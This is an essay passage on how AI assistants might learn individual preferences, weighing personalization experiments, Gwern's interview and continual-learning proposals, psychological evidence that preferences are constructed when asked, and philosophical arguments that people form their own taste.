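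Eldagla and colleagues also built an improved version that splits each user's weights into a part shared by everyone and a personal part, and it reached 67% accuracy. When they deleted the personal parts, accuracy changed by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The improvement had come from a better estimate of what people in general like. For 60 new users, adding personal weights after five choices made predictions about one percentage point worse, and adding them brought no gain even after 50 choices.

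The researchers tested whether their method could detect personal tastes. They created 60 artificial users with known and often opposite preferences. Personal weights gave 91% accuracy for these users, compared with 52% for one set of weights shared by everyone. They also added an artificial preference to the real PRISM data, which raised accuracy from 54% to 83%. So the method works when personal tastes are strong and take the form it was designed to detect.

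Real tastes may be weaker or take another form. The method may also never have had access to them, because its input came from a reward model trained on pooled choices, which may discard the features that only some people care about. Newer methods such as *PerSPL* (2026) keep LoRe's basic design, fixing the shared components and fitting only the new user's weights, so they also assume that a small set of weights can describe a person.

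These results give some support to the view that a well-trained model needs to ask very little. The shared weights worked as well for strangers as for the people in the training data, so asking strangers questions would have gained nothing. But the model was still wrong about a third of the choices. Some of those were probably careless clicks that nobody could predict, but a personal assistant would need to get the rest right.

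### Training a model to interview

However good the prior, some answers have to come from the person, and the assistant has to decide what to ask. Standard personality tests are inefficient for this because everyone gets the same questions, including those whose answers a model could have guessed. Prompting a language model to conduct an interview may be no better, since it might just imitate a stereotypical psychoanalyst. Gwern's *Meta-Learning Information-Maximizing Personality Surveys* proposes a way to train this skill:

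1. Collect people's answers to as many psychological tests as possible. Store each one as a triple made up of the question, the answer and an ID number for the person. A few people who took every test are more useful than thousands who took one each.
2. Train a language model on the triples until it can predict how a given person will answer a question, and which person is likely to have given a set of answers.
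3. Score each question by how much the person's answer raises the log-likelihood of the correct ID.
4. For each person, find the question with the highest score, then the best question to ask after it, and continue until the model is almost certain who the person is.
5. Train the model again on these short interviews, so that it learns to ask new people the same sort of questions.

With 1,024 people in the dataset, the model starts by giving each person a probability of 1 in 1,024. If someone gives an answer shared by a quarter of the dataset, their probability rises to 1 in 256, a gain of two bits. An answer that everyone gives adds no information. The search in step 4 is quick because the tests contain only a few thousand questions in total. Gwern suggests that the same method could work for visual taste, with pictures as the questions and a thumbs up or down as the answer.

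An interviewer trained in this way can ask only the questions that appear in the tests. Gwern's solution is to have the model invent people. It would generate a new interview, give the imaginary respondent an ID and train on the result, repeating this until there were perhaps 10,000 simulated people who could answer any question. The developer could then ask them every question in a large collection of web pages, search for the most informative sequences as before, and train the model on those.

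The proposal includes no experiment, and the simulated people are its weakest part because their answers can only reflect the model's existing assumptions about how people differ. If the model wrongly predicts that everyone who loves opera dislikes camping, all the simulated opera lovers will dislike camping, and the interviewer will learn not to ask opera lovers about it. Gwern plans to add interviews with real people to the training data, which could correct the mistake, but only if the interviewer still sometimes asks questions whose answers it already predicts confidently.

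Another difficulty is that the score rewards identifying a person, which is different from describing them. Singling out any one of the world's roughly eight billion people takes only about 33 bits (log₂ of eight billion). A passport number identifies its owner in one answer but reveals nothing about what they like to eat. Identification would be enough if a complete record of everybody's tastes existed, and about 120 well-chosen questions could then find the right entry even with one answer in five wrong. But compiling that record would first require learning the tastes of all eight billion people.

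Within Gwern's dataset, identifying a person is a reasonable substitute for describing them, because each ID comes with all of that person's other answers. A new user has no entry in the dataset, so Gwern accepts that guessing their ID is meaningless and wants only the interview. But the model will have learned to favour questions with rare answers, whether or not those answers help predict anything else. Being born on 29 February, for example, is highly identifying but probably predicts little else about a person. This problem matters more once the questions come from the whole web instead of from psychologists. A better score might be how much an answer improves the model's predictions of the person's other answers, which a developer could calculate from the same data.

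### An assistant that asks less over time

*Guardian Angels* proposes a complete assistant that combines a strong prior with this kind of questioning. Each person would have a language model trained to imitate them, instead of sharing one chatbot personality with everybody else. The model would start from their emails, chat logs and other writing, and then act as they would, but faster and on many more tasks.

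The main technical difference from current chatbots is that the model would keep learning. A chatbot's weights, the numbers set during training, normally stay fixed while people use it, so a correction lasts only as long as it remains in the conversation or in a file of notes. Gwern proposes continually updating the weights on whatever the person writes or corrects, a technique known as dynamic evaluation. Someone who has explained once that they never take flights before 9 a.m. should not have to explain it again. To stop the model from forgetting its other skills, the developer would mix in a small amount of older training data.

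The assistant also needs to know when to ask. Gwern suggests training several copies of the model slightly differently and comparing their predictions. If they all predict that the person would decline an invitation, the assistant declines it, and if they disagree, it asks. Gwern already uses a simpler version for interviews, in which a language model generates many questions, writes several plausible answers to each, and picks the most interesting question. The questions are often so demanding that Gwern needs a break after answering one. The number of questions can therefore understate how much work the person still does, because an assistant that skips the easy ones still asks the most demanding.

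Gwern expects the number of questions to start high and, for a constant amount of work, fall towards "a few hard, informative questions per day", but never to zero. Gwern considers an assistant that never asks "unaligned or uncalibrated or incompetent", and wants to eliminate only the wasted interruptions. Gwern thinks this approach could achieve more than 99% autonomy. At 99%, an assistant that made 1,000 decisions a day would still ask its owner ten questions, and the number would grow again as it took on more work.

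The model can be expected to ask fewer questions over time because the person can correct its mistakes. A correction shows the system what it should have done, while the reward in ordinary reinforcement learning shows only how well it did. Gwern points to research on imitation learning, where algorithms such as DAgger learn quickly because an expert supplies the right action in the situations the learner gets into. However, the mathematical guarantees for such methods are limited. They cover only how closely the learner will approach the best imitation its model can produce, which may not be a good one, and they assume that the expert's answers are reliable. If a person's answers changed from one month to the next, the model would have to keep asking.

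Gwern's experience shows that a lot of data does not guarantee a good imitation. Gwern has published millions of words, many of which are in language models' training data. Yet in Gwern's judgement, GPT-3 imitated this writing better in 2020 than the far more capable GPT-5.5 Pro did in 2026. Gwern blames the training that turns a language model into a helpful assistant, because it imposes one personality on everything the model writes. If that is right, current chatbots may have the knowledge needed for a good prior, but in a form that is hard to use.

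*Guardian Angels* describes a prototype, planned for summer 2026, that would test this view. Gwern would train an existing model with fewer than 100 billion parameters on about a gigabyte of personal text, including more than a million chat messages. One test would be whether the model could turn a single sentence, such as "Why pay toilets are not a public good", into an essay that Gwern would publish unchanged. Another would be whether it could answer readers' questions in a way Gwern would endorse, and whether it improved after training on the corrected answers. The essay gives no results for either test. Gwern chose this case because it should be the easiest, so even a success would not show how many questions the assistant would have to ask someone who has written almost nothing.

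## The view that many preferences do not exist until someone asks

The bandwidth argument and the case for a strong prior both assume that a person has an answer before anyone asks. A person's ranking of 20 restaurants contains 61 bits to convey or predict only if the ranking already exists. Psychologists have found many situations in which people seem to work out what they prefer while answering, using whatever the question brings to mind. They call the result a constructed preference. If this is common, an assistant's questions help create the preferences it is trying to learn, and its records of them depend partly on how it asked.

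### Choosing a bet and pricing it

The classic evidence comes from Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971). They showed 173 male students pairs of imaginary bets. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Both are worth about $3.95 on average. The students chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would sell each one for.

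Someone who prefers a safe bet to a long shot should ask a higher price to sell it. Yet 127 of the students (73%) asked a higher price for the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. Indifference does not explain this, since the students who contradicted themselves had rated their original preferences as just as strong as the other students had.

Carelessness doesn't explain the results either. These are the shares of all responses to the six pairs that Lichtenstein and Slovic analysed:

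| | Higher price for safe bet | Higher price for long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Chose safe bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose long shot | 3.1% | 45.9% |

Suppose that a true preference for the safe bet lies behind a share p of the responses, and that students make random errors at one rate when choosing and at another when pricing. Call the four cells a, b, c and d, reading across each row. The two error rates then cancel out, leaving

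p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c))

With these figures the right-hand side is about 0.29. No value of p fits, because p(1 − p) is at most 0.25, when p is 0.5. Even at p = 0.5, the two kinds of contradiction should be equally common, but one was nearly 14 times as common as the other.

Lichtenstein and Slovic think people use different mental procedures to price a bet and to choose between two bets. People setting a price start from the amount they could win and don't lower it enough to account for the odds. When they choose between bets, they have no such starting point and give the odds more weight.

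Lichtenstein and Slovic then ran a version with real winnings, in which 14 students went through every choice and price three times, with reminders of their earlier answers before the last round. Six students still reversed every time they had chosen the safe bet, and five did so some of the time. In a transcript they released, one student chose a 35-in-36 chance of 400 points over an 11-in-36 chance of 1,600 points all three times. He priced the safe bet at 400 points each time and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550, so his prices consistently ranked the bets in the opposite order from his choices. At his final prices, an experimenter could sell him the long shot for 550 points, swap it for the safe bet he preferred, buy that back for 400 and repeat, making 150 points a round.

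The researchers pointed out such contradictions to 11 of the students. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so after the experimenter explained this trick. The other two stood by everything they had said.

### Prices that follow an arbitrary number

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. The researchers asked each student whether they would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. The students knew that either answer might lead to a real purchase. Those with digits in the top fifth offered $56 on average for the keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. The students still agreed about relative value, since more than 95% would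 pay more for the keyboard than for a trackball.

Ariely and colleagues propose that people start with only a range of acceptable prices. Someone who might pay anything from $5 to $30 for an ordinary wine may accept it at $25. To be consistent, they must then value a better wine at more than $25, and their later answers follow the same pattern. An assistant could therefore collect a long series of consistent answers from a person even if its first question had set the overall level of those answers.

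The students could have taken the digits as a hint about what the products cost, although they knew where the digits came from. A second experiment makes that explanation less likely, because it used something that people had just experienced and that has no market price. Participants at MIT heard an unpleasant tone for 30 seconds. The experimenters asked some whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. Everyone then named the smallest payment they would accept to hear it again for various lengths of time. The 50-cent group asked for 60 cents on average, the 10-cent group for 40, and people who had seen no number for 44. The effect did not fade as people heard the tone more.

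These effects are probably smaller outside the original experiments. Each fifth of the business students contained only about 11 people, and the digits explained 10% to 27% of the variation in what students would pay, depending on the product. In 2012 the economists Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis repeated the procedure and found very weak anchoring with ordinary goods and none with lotteries. The threefold gap for the keyboard is therefore a poor guide to how much an assistant's first question would shift an average user.

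### Asking for reasons

People often fail to notice when someone attributes the wrong preference to them, though they should notice if they retrieved their preferences from memory. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the participant had rejected, then asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants noticed 13% of the swaps at once, and the figure was at most 26% when counting everyone who later claimed to have noticed something. They did no better when the faces looked less alike.

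Most participants explained a choice they had not made, and independent raters found these explanations as detailed, confident and emotional as explanations of real choices. Some participants mentioned features that only the substituted face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman. In a later experiment that swapped jams and teas, tasters noticed no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

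Like Nisbett and Wilson's stocking experiment, this is good evidence that people can be wrong about their reasons, but weaker evidence that they had no preference. A participant may have liked the blonde woman's face better, pointed to it, and then paid little attention to a photograph that no longer mattered. A few explanations fitted only the original face, so some trace of the first choice remained.

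Asking for reasons can also change what people choose. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) showed 43 female students five posters: a Monet, a Van Gogh and three humorous ones. Half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the rest wrote about their studies. Everyone then privately chose a poster to take home. Of the students who had not given reasons, 95% chose a painting, compared with 64% of those who had.

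About 25 days later the researchers phoned to ask whether the students still had the poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it, how much they liked it, and what they would sell it for. The students who had given reasons were less satisfied. Wilson and colleagues think that explaining a choice draws attention to whatever is easy to put into words, and that the humour of a cat poster is easier to describe than the appeal of a Monet. Over the following weeks, each student went back to judging pictures in her usual way and came to regret the choice.

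That account counts against asking people for reasons as a way to elicit their preferences, but it supports the existence of taste, because the students need a usual way of judging pictures to go back to. The sample is small. Students who gave reasons and still took a painting were also less satisfied than the control group, so choosing a cat poster cannot fully explain the lower satisfaction. Even so, an assistant that asked "What do you like about this one?" before every purchase could plausibly make its advice worse.

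### How the order of reasons affects the answer

Query theory, which dates from 2007, offers a mechanism for many of these effects. It holds that people decide by asking themselves a series of questions and searching memory for answers to each in turn. The first question brings up the most material, which then makes it harder to remember anything on the other side. Columbia Business School's *Query Theory and Aspect Listing* gives the example of choosing between a $40 gift card today and a $45 card in a week. Two people may have the same considerations stored in memory, but one who first thinks of a book they want to read tonight will tend to think of more reasons to take the card now, while one who first thinks that they need nothing at present will tend to think of reasons to wait.

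Researchers test this by asking people to list their thoughts in order as they decide. They then calculate a score,

2 × (median position of thoughts against − median position of thoughts in favour) / number of thoughts

If a person lists two thoughts in favour of an option and then two against it, the median positions are 1.5 for the thoughts in favour and 3.5 for those against, so the score is 2 × (3.5 − 1.5)/4 = 1. Listing the thoughts against first gives a score of −1.

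Researchers used the score early on to explain the endowment effect, in which people ask more to give something up than they would pay to get it. Sellers scored 0.62 and buyers 0.26, which suggests that sellers think of an object's attractions sooner. When experimenters told people to consider the reasons in the opposite order, the gap in prices shrank or disappeared. The traditional explanation is loss aversion, the idea that losses hurt more than equal gains please. *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion* (Chapman, Dean and colleagues, 2023) replicated the endowment effect for lotteries among 4,000 American adults, but found little evidence connecting it with aversion to losses in risky choices. This result is compatible with query theory but doesn't confirm it.

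*A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects* (Composto, Duncan and colleagues, 2025) combines results from 27 papers and is the best overall test of the theory. Describing the same options differently shifted the order of people's thoughts by 0.34 standard deviations. It normally changed their choices by 0.92 standard deviations, but by only 0.39 when experimenters controlled the order of thoughts. Order therefore seems to account for more than half of the effect of wording, but not all of it. Some of the researchers helped develop the theory, so an independent meta-analysis would be useful.

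An assistant influences this order whenever it writes. If it describes a hotel as "ten minutes from the beach, no lift", the reader thinks first about swimming, but if it mentions the lack of a lift first, the reader may have half decided against the hotel before reading about the beach.

### Whether experience uncovers a real preference

Many economists reply that such experiments catch people before they have worked out what they want. Charles Plott called this the discovered preference hypothesis in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). According to Sugden's *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* (2024), Plott holds that everyone has coherent preferences but may not reveal them in an unfamiliar task. In his view, people with good enough incentives and enough practice get past their biases and choose according to the preferences they had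 all along.

The poster study fits this fairly well, and so do the six gamblers who readily corrected themselves. But those six might equally have made up a consistent preference on the spot to satisfy the experimenter, and we can't tell which from the interviews. Sugden and several colleagues tested the hypothesis directly around 2000 and found that people often kept violating the standard theory of rational choice after practicing repeatedly for real money, sometimes in markets.

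The psychologist Daniel Kahneman objected to the form of Plott's explanation. People overestimate distances in fog, and this error shows that they use blur to judge distance in clear weather too. A theory that explained only the errors would not explain how people judge distance accurately. By the same reasoning, psychologists still have to explain how a person arrives at a stable preference.

In an email exchange that Sugden published, Kahneman took a position between the two sides. He thought that people who give conflicting answers can sometimes recognise one of them as closer to their "true self". In his example, people considered whether they would buy another theatre ticket after losing one, and whether they would buy a ticket after losing the same amount in cash. Those who considered the lost ticket first often refused, then changed to buying when they considered the lost cash. Those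 who considered the lost cash first decided to buy, and did not change their minds when they considered the lost ticket. Apparently, people trusted the cash version more. But when people saw that they had answered the same question differently depending on whether it was about saving lives or losing them, they were "dumbfounded" and had no sense that either answer was the real one. Kahneman described both observations as informal, and Sugden doubts that people judge so consistently which of their answers is the true one.

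In *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?*, Simonson argues that people have some inherent preferences, which exist before anyone elicits them. He accepts that construction often matters but argues that much of the evidence for it reflects how hard people find it to judge absolute values and trade-offs. People may be sure they want a keyboard more than a trackball, but most don't know what the keyboard is worth to them in dollars, so they rely on any available comparison. According to *The Synthesis of Preference*, a commentary on Simonson's article, he also complains that researchers overstate construction by choosing the methods most likely to produce it. Lichtenstein and Slovic did design their bets to cause reversals, by pairing bets of nearly equal value. Someone offered a $4 bet and a $400 bet at the same odds would presumably choose and price them consistently.

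*Preference construction and preference stability* (2008), a reply to Simonson, points out that constructed preferences can still be stable, because a person who forms an opinion afresh each time from the same memories, in the same order, will keep reaching the same opinion. The reply also calls the term "inherent" unclear and notes that construction can affect how much people enjoy the result, as well as what they expect to enjoy. If so, an assistant cannot treat satisfaction afterwards as a neutral test of what someone wanted.

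A neutral way to ask people what they prefer would settle much of this debate, but nobody has found one. *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay* reports 22 studies in which context swayed people less when they named prices than when they chose between options. The studies varied context by, for example, describing options in terms of gains or losses, or adding a third option designed to make one of the others look better. These results are a problem for reward models, which developers train mostly on choices. But switching to prices would introduce a different influence, because arbitrary digits can shift the prices people name.

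### When a correct prediction is not enough

Suppose a developer trains two models on the student who priced the long shot at 550 points. The first, trained only on his choices, correctly predicts that he will choose the safe bet. The second, trained only on his prices, correctly predicts that he will price the long shot higher. An assistant that must pick one bet for him would pick the safe bet if it relied on the first model and the long shot if it relied on the second. Greater accuracy would not resolve the conflict, because both predictions are already correct and there may be no further fact about which bet he wants.

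A person who gives conflicting answers may have a stable preference but sometimes report it wrongly, have a preference that depends on the context, or have no preference. Suppose an assistant asks someone to choose between hotels A and B several times with each of two wordings, and each answer is independent of the others. If the person picks A with probability q under one wording, two answers to that wording agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². The table gives an example of each of the three cases.

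| | Picks A, wording 1 | Picks A, wording 2 | Answers agree, same wording | Answers agree, different wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable preference, reported with noise | 90% | 90% | 82% | 82% |
| Preference depends on wording | 90% | 10% | 82% | 18% |
| No preference | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Telling the top two rows apart requires changing the question's wording, not just repeating the question. In both rows, a model given the wording can predict the answer 90% of the time. The bottom row is also harder to spot in practice, because someone with no preference can appear to have a firm one by repeating a remembered answer.

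*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* urges developers to run such checks before training on people's ratings, and to watch for raters who read the instructions differently. Some may take "helpful" to mean informative, for example, and others emotionally supportive. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases, though judgements of harm are not matters of taste. A filter based on repeated questions would also keep the gambling student, who answered each kind of question consistently.

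The same paper defends training on some constructed preferences. If someone chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, it is reasonable to count that as a weak preference for A. But the percentage depends on which contexts the developer includes. The person in the middle row would choose A 70% of the time if three-quarters of the questions in a dataset used the first wording, but only 30% of the time if three-quarters used the second.

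When answers vary because of noise, the assistant should ask again and average them. When wording changes the answer, it can show the person both answers and ask which they stand by. This will work for choices like the theatre ticket, but not for those that leave people dumbfounded. When someone has no preference, further questions do harm, because the person will feel bound by whatever they happen to answer. The assistant would do better to pick something sensible, admit that the choice was arbitrary, and not record it as something the person likes. That also leaves them free to form their own taste later.

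### Whether values are firmer ground

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) accepts that people construct their preferences, and argues that they do so out of values, norms and reasons. On this view, a preference is useful evidence about all three and can stand in for a person's values, but AI developers should not make satisfying it the goal.

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) sets out three assumptions behind the position that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject and call "preferentist": that preferences represent human values adequately, that being rational means satisfying one's preferences as fully as possible, and that fitting AI to data about preferences is a sound way to make it safe. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to reason about whether a preference is a good one to act on, and to distinguish judging something good of its kind from preferring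 it all things considered. For example, a rater may think one image is the better horror poster but not want it in the bedroom.

This would help with some conflicting answers. Suppose a traveller prefers the hotel by the station in one comparison and the hotel with the garden in another. If the purpose of the trip is to let her husband's knee recover, the assistant has a reason to choose the hotel with the garden, and can explain it to her.

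But the assistant still has to find out what the traveller values, and the experiments on reasons suggest that asking may not work. People sincerely gave reasons for choosing faces they had rejected, and students who wrote down their reasons before picking a poster liked it less a month later than students who had not. The assistant could infer values from choices instead, but choices depend on how the question is worded. Even stable values may not determine a preference. Someone may always care about both thrift and adventure but have no fixed rate for trading one against the other. According to query theory, that rate would depend on which value came to mind first, so it would not be settled until someone asked.

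Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also suggest aligning AI systems with the norms of their social roles, on terms that people with different values could accept. This part of the proposal avoids the difficulty better, because people can agree on a norm without measuring anyone's preferences. For example, they can agree that a travel agent should mention that a fare is non-refundable, whatever the client turns out to prefer. Such norms can require an assistant to be honest, keep to a budget and ask before spending a lot of money. They help much less in choosing between a Monet and a Van Gogh, where the client's only reason may be liking one more.

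## The view that a person's taste is theirs to form

Suppose Ana, who mostly listens to folk songs, decides to spend the winter learning to like free jazz. The music has no fixed chords and often no steady beat, and the first record sounds to her like a band tuning up. An assistant with access to her listening history can estimate how likely she is to succeed. If 20% of similar listeners who tried such records were still playing them a year later, a 20% chance that Ana will be too is a reasonable forecast, and more data about her would make it more accurate.

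Ana plays some records twice and gives up on others. She notices that she can follow the drummer even when she can't follow the saxophones, goes to a concert, and decides which kinds of noise she wants to spend her evenings listening to. By spring she has a taste in free jazz, which she did not have in October. The assistant treats that taste as a fact to discover from evidence, but Ana forms it by trying things, judging them and deciding what to care about.

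The people in the experiments on constructed preferences also formed new preferences, but most did so within minutes, while Ana forms hers slowly and on purpose. Those who hold that her taste is hers to form think an accurate forecast of the outcome cannot replace this work, much as correctly predicting a student's exam mark doesn't teach the student anything.

### Deciding and forecasting

The philosopher Richard Moran gives the best-known account of why someone's own answer differs from a forecast. In *Precis of Authority and Estrangement* (2004), he distinguishes two kinds of question that people ask about their own minds. A person answers a theoretical question, such as "What is it that I feel about him?", by discovering a feeling that is already there. They answer a deliberative question, such as "What do I think about the chances of getting there on time?", by making up their mind.

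If someone asks Ana whether she believes it will rain, she looks at the sky, not at a record of her past beliefs. Moran calls this transparency, because Ana answers a question about herself by answering one about the world. An answer reached this way is an avowal. By giving it, she tells others what she believes and commits herself to the belief, so they can ask her to defend it. An assistant might report just as accurately that Ana believes it will rain, but the report would not commit her to anything.

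To illustrate the danger of confusing the two questions, Moran borrows Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a gambler who has sworn to stop and now stands in front of the gaming table. If the gambler consults his history to work out what he will do, he will predict that he is going to play. The prediction may be excellent, but he is using it to avoid a decision that is still his to make. A gambler who ignores his history and trusts a new resolution is also evading something, the facts about himself. Moran thinks people have to be both realistic about themselves and answerable for what they do, and that meeting either demand can look like an excuse for escaping the other.

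Ana is in a milder version of this position. If she has dropped three hobbies in three years, an assistant helps her by reminding her of it, because she can then borrow the records instead of buying them. But if she reads the 20% forecast and concludes that free jazz isn't for her, she is relying on a statistic about other listeners to settle a question she has barely looked into herself.

Moran's account fits belief better than it fits liking. Ana may become convinced that a record is excellent and still not enjoy it, and no argument will change how it sounds to her. Deliberation can even do harm. It seems to have made the students who gave reasons before choosing a poster less satisfied with their choice. If forming a taste meant reasoning one's way to it, that result would be strong evidence against this view.

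Gertler describes a thinker who struggles to bring her belief into line with her reasons and manages it only by non-rational methods, and argues that she is still responsible for the belief and that her struggle expresses her agency. By the same reasoning, Ana's taste could be her own even if she acquired it by playing the same record every night while cooking until it stopped sounding like noise. An assistant can still do plenty to help, such as suggesting an approachable record to start with, as a knowledgeable friend would, while leaving her to form the taste herself.

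### Hearing it for oneself

The usual starting point in aesthetics is the acquaintance principle, which Richard Wollheim stated in the 1980 edition of *Art and Its Objects*. It holds that a judgement of aesthetic value has to rest on first-hand experience of the object, and that people can pass such judgements on to each other only within narrow limits. Ana can tell someone that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain because chemists told her so. But even if a hundred critics tell her that a record is gorgeous, it would be odd for her to call it gorgeous before she has heard it, though she can say that it is supposed to be.

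An assistant's predictions have the same limit as the critics' opinions. If the assistant is right 99% of the time about which records Ana will find gorgeous, she has an excellent reason to play whatever it recommends, but she still has no opinion of a record until she has played it. The principle therefore allows an AI to choose what she hears next. It rules out only replacing her verdict with a prediction, for instance by posting a glowing review in her name of an album she has never played.

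Wollheim's principle doesn't explain why anyone should care about experiencing art first-hand. In *Autonomy and Aesthetic Engagement*, Nguyen starts from a conflict between people's desire to judge art correctly and their desire to reach those judgements by their own efforts. If only correctness mattered, it would be sensible to defer to experts. Nguyen argues that appreciation is something like a game, in which people accept restrictions because the restrictions make the activity worth doing.

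According to UC Irvine's announcement of a talk by Nguyen, *The (Very Social, Extremely Pluralist) Engagement Theory of Aesthetic Value*, the restrictions are social norms against relying on testimony and on scientific methods such as gathering evidence, sorting it into categories and generalising. Recommender systems use much the same methods. In *Art as a Shelter from Science*, Nguyen says that people do science to get the right answers but engage in appreciation for the sake of the activity. On this account, an assistant that handed Ana a list of the 20 free jazz records she would eventually love would give her the result without the activity, like a helicopter that drops a climber on the summit.

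*Autonomy and aesthetic valuing* challenges this explanation. It describes Nguyen's account as inverting ordinary inquiry, because people would care about reaching good aesthetic beliefs for the sake of the effort, rather than making the effort to reach good beliefs. It also objects that the account gets the value of aesthetic belief wrong and conflicts with the restrictions on testimony it is meant to explain.

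The first objection looks right in Ana's case. Someone who loses a good game of chess may still have had a good evening, but Ana would feel she had missed something if she learned in spring that she had misheard everything, and that the passages she admired were faults in her loudspeakers. She wants to hear what is in the music, not only to have spent the winter listening for it. But this hardly supports replacing her with a predictor, since a list of records would not let her hear what is in them either.

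Nguyen's norms also apply much more strongly in some areas than in others. Few people want to work out their own verdict on shampoo, and many are happy to let a waiter choose the wine. An assistant that predicts well could take over these choices and leave its owner more time for the few areas where they enjoy judging for themselves. But only the person can say which areas those are, and the answer may change, as it did when Ana became curious about jazz.

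In *But where does taste come from?*, the programmer Christine Lemmer-Webber (2026) makes a more practical argument, which does not depend on any theory of appreciation. Lemmer-Webber accepts as reasonable another blogger's definition of taste: judgement that comes from experience and intuition and lets someone tell good from bad without necessarily being able to explain why. Lemmer-Webber argues that people acquire this judgement by making things. They try something they expect to be interesting and find they dislike it, or they work around a weakness and the workaround becomes their style.

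If that is right, failures are part of how taste develops, and an assistant that filtered out every record Ana was likely to dislike would slow that process for her. Lemmer-Webber offers no study to support this, and writes about people who make things, while Ana only wants to listen. Still, a listener plausibly learns something from a record she hates, if only what to avoid. What happens when predictions narrow the choices people see is partly an empirical question, and there is separate evidence on it.

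### Wanting a taste one does not yet have

Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018), which is about how people come to value things they do not value yet, offers a reason for Ana to spend her evenings on records she doesn't enjoy. One of Callard's examples is a student in a music appreciation class. The student listens for the sake of something she expects to understand better later, and she knows that her present grasp of it is poor. She wants more than a grade, which would give her no reason to keep listening after the exam, but she doesn't yet hear what is good in the music, or she wouldn't need the class. Callard calls this kind of reason proleptic, meaning that it anticipates a value the person has yet to acquire.

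Ana's behaviour gives an assistant little sign of any of this. She skips tracks after 40 seconds, rates the albums low, and puts on folk songs afterwards to recover. An assistant using a reward model fitted to these choices would steer her away from free jazz within a week, and the model would be predicting her choices correctly.

She can largely fix this by telling the assistant, "I want to learn to like this." The assistant should give that sentence, which carries perhaps 30 bits, more weight than hundreds of skipped tracks. To that extent, Callard's argument supports listening to what people say and is not an objection to modelling them. But Ana can't tell the assistant which parts of free jazz she will come to value, or why, because she doesn't know herself.

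L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) raises a problem that more information from Ana would not solve. Some experiences teach people what they could not have learned in any other way, such as what a durian tastes like. Some also change what people care about. Becoming a parent may do both. The standard way to decide whether to try something is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add up the results. If Ana has a probability p of coming to love free jazz, the calculation is

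value of trying = p × (value of loving it) + (1 − p) × (value of not loving it)

An assistant can estimate p from data about other listeners, but Ana has to supply the two values, and she can't judge the first because she doesn't know what loving free jazz is like. It is also unclear whether her preferences before or after the winter should set that value. In October she would rather have a winter of folk songs, but in spring she may think the winter of jazz was the best thing she did all year.

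The assistant could ask people who have already made the change. Most jazz lovers are presumably glad that they learned to love jazz, but they are judging by the preferences they acquired, and people who came to love golf are probably glad too. If an assistant could predict perfectly how satisfied Ana would be a year after taking up each of a hundred pursuits, it might find 30 that she would look back on with equal pleasure, and the forecast would give her no basis for choosing among them. Paul suggests that in such cases people can choose based on whether they want to find out what the new life is like, which Ana can decide in October.

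Even *Guardian Angels*, Gwern's ambitious proposal for predicting a person, leaves people room to form their own taste. One of its three core principles is that the assistant should help its user develop their ideals, morals and personality. Gwern argues that a model trained on "average, undifferentiated, inchoate" preferences would be mediocre, so the user has to keep developing and give it "something meaningful *to* learn to emulate". He thus treats prediction and the formation of taste as complementary, with the model handling whatever the person has already worked out.

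Under another of Gwern's principles, the assistant must not guide its user in any way that does not derive from the user. The two principles can conflict. An assistant that imitates Ana as she was in October will play folk songs, while one that nudges her towards jazz is guiding her. Her own resolution removes the conflict, because the nudge then derives from her. If someone has made no such resolution, the assistant either leaves them as they are or chooses a direction for them. Updating the model on everything the person writes does not help, because the model can only follow a change that has already begun.

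### Predicting what someone would want after reflection

The main reply is that a good model could predict both what Ana wants now and what she would want if she had heard the records, read about them and thought it over.

Philosophers have long defined a person's good in roughly these terms. According to ideal-adviser theories, what is good for someone is what a fully informed, clear-thinking version of them would recommend. In Peter Railton's 1986 version, the adviser considers what they would want their ordinary self to want, since advice that suits someone who knows everything may not suit someone who doesn't. An ideal Ana who knows what it is like both to love free jazz and to give up on it could tell the real Ana whether to carry on.

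Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed something similar as a goal for a superintelligent AI in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). The AI would act on what people would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". In his simplest example, Fred wants box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. An AI that understands Fred gives him box B. Ana's skipped tracks may be like Fred's request for box A.

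This reply is a good answer to the charge that prediction would freeze people as they are. It can also accommodate much of what Nguyen and Callard say, because it counts an assistant that spoiled Ana's winter as a poor predictor. If Ana would prefer on reflection to work out her taste for herself, an assistant that predicts her reflections will predict that too, and will leave her alone with the records.

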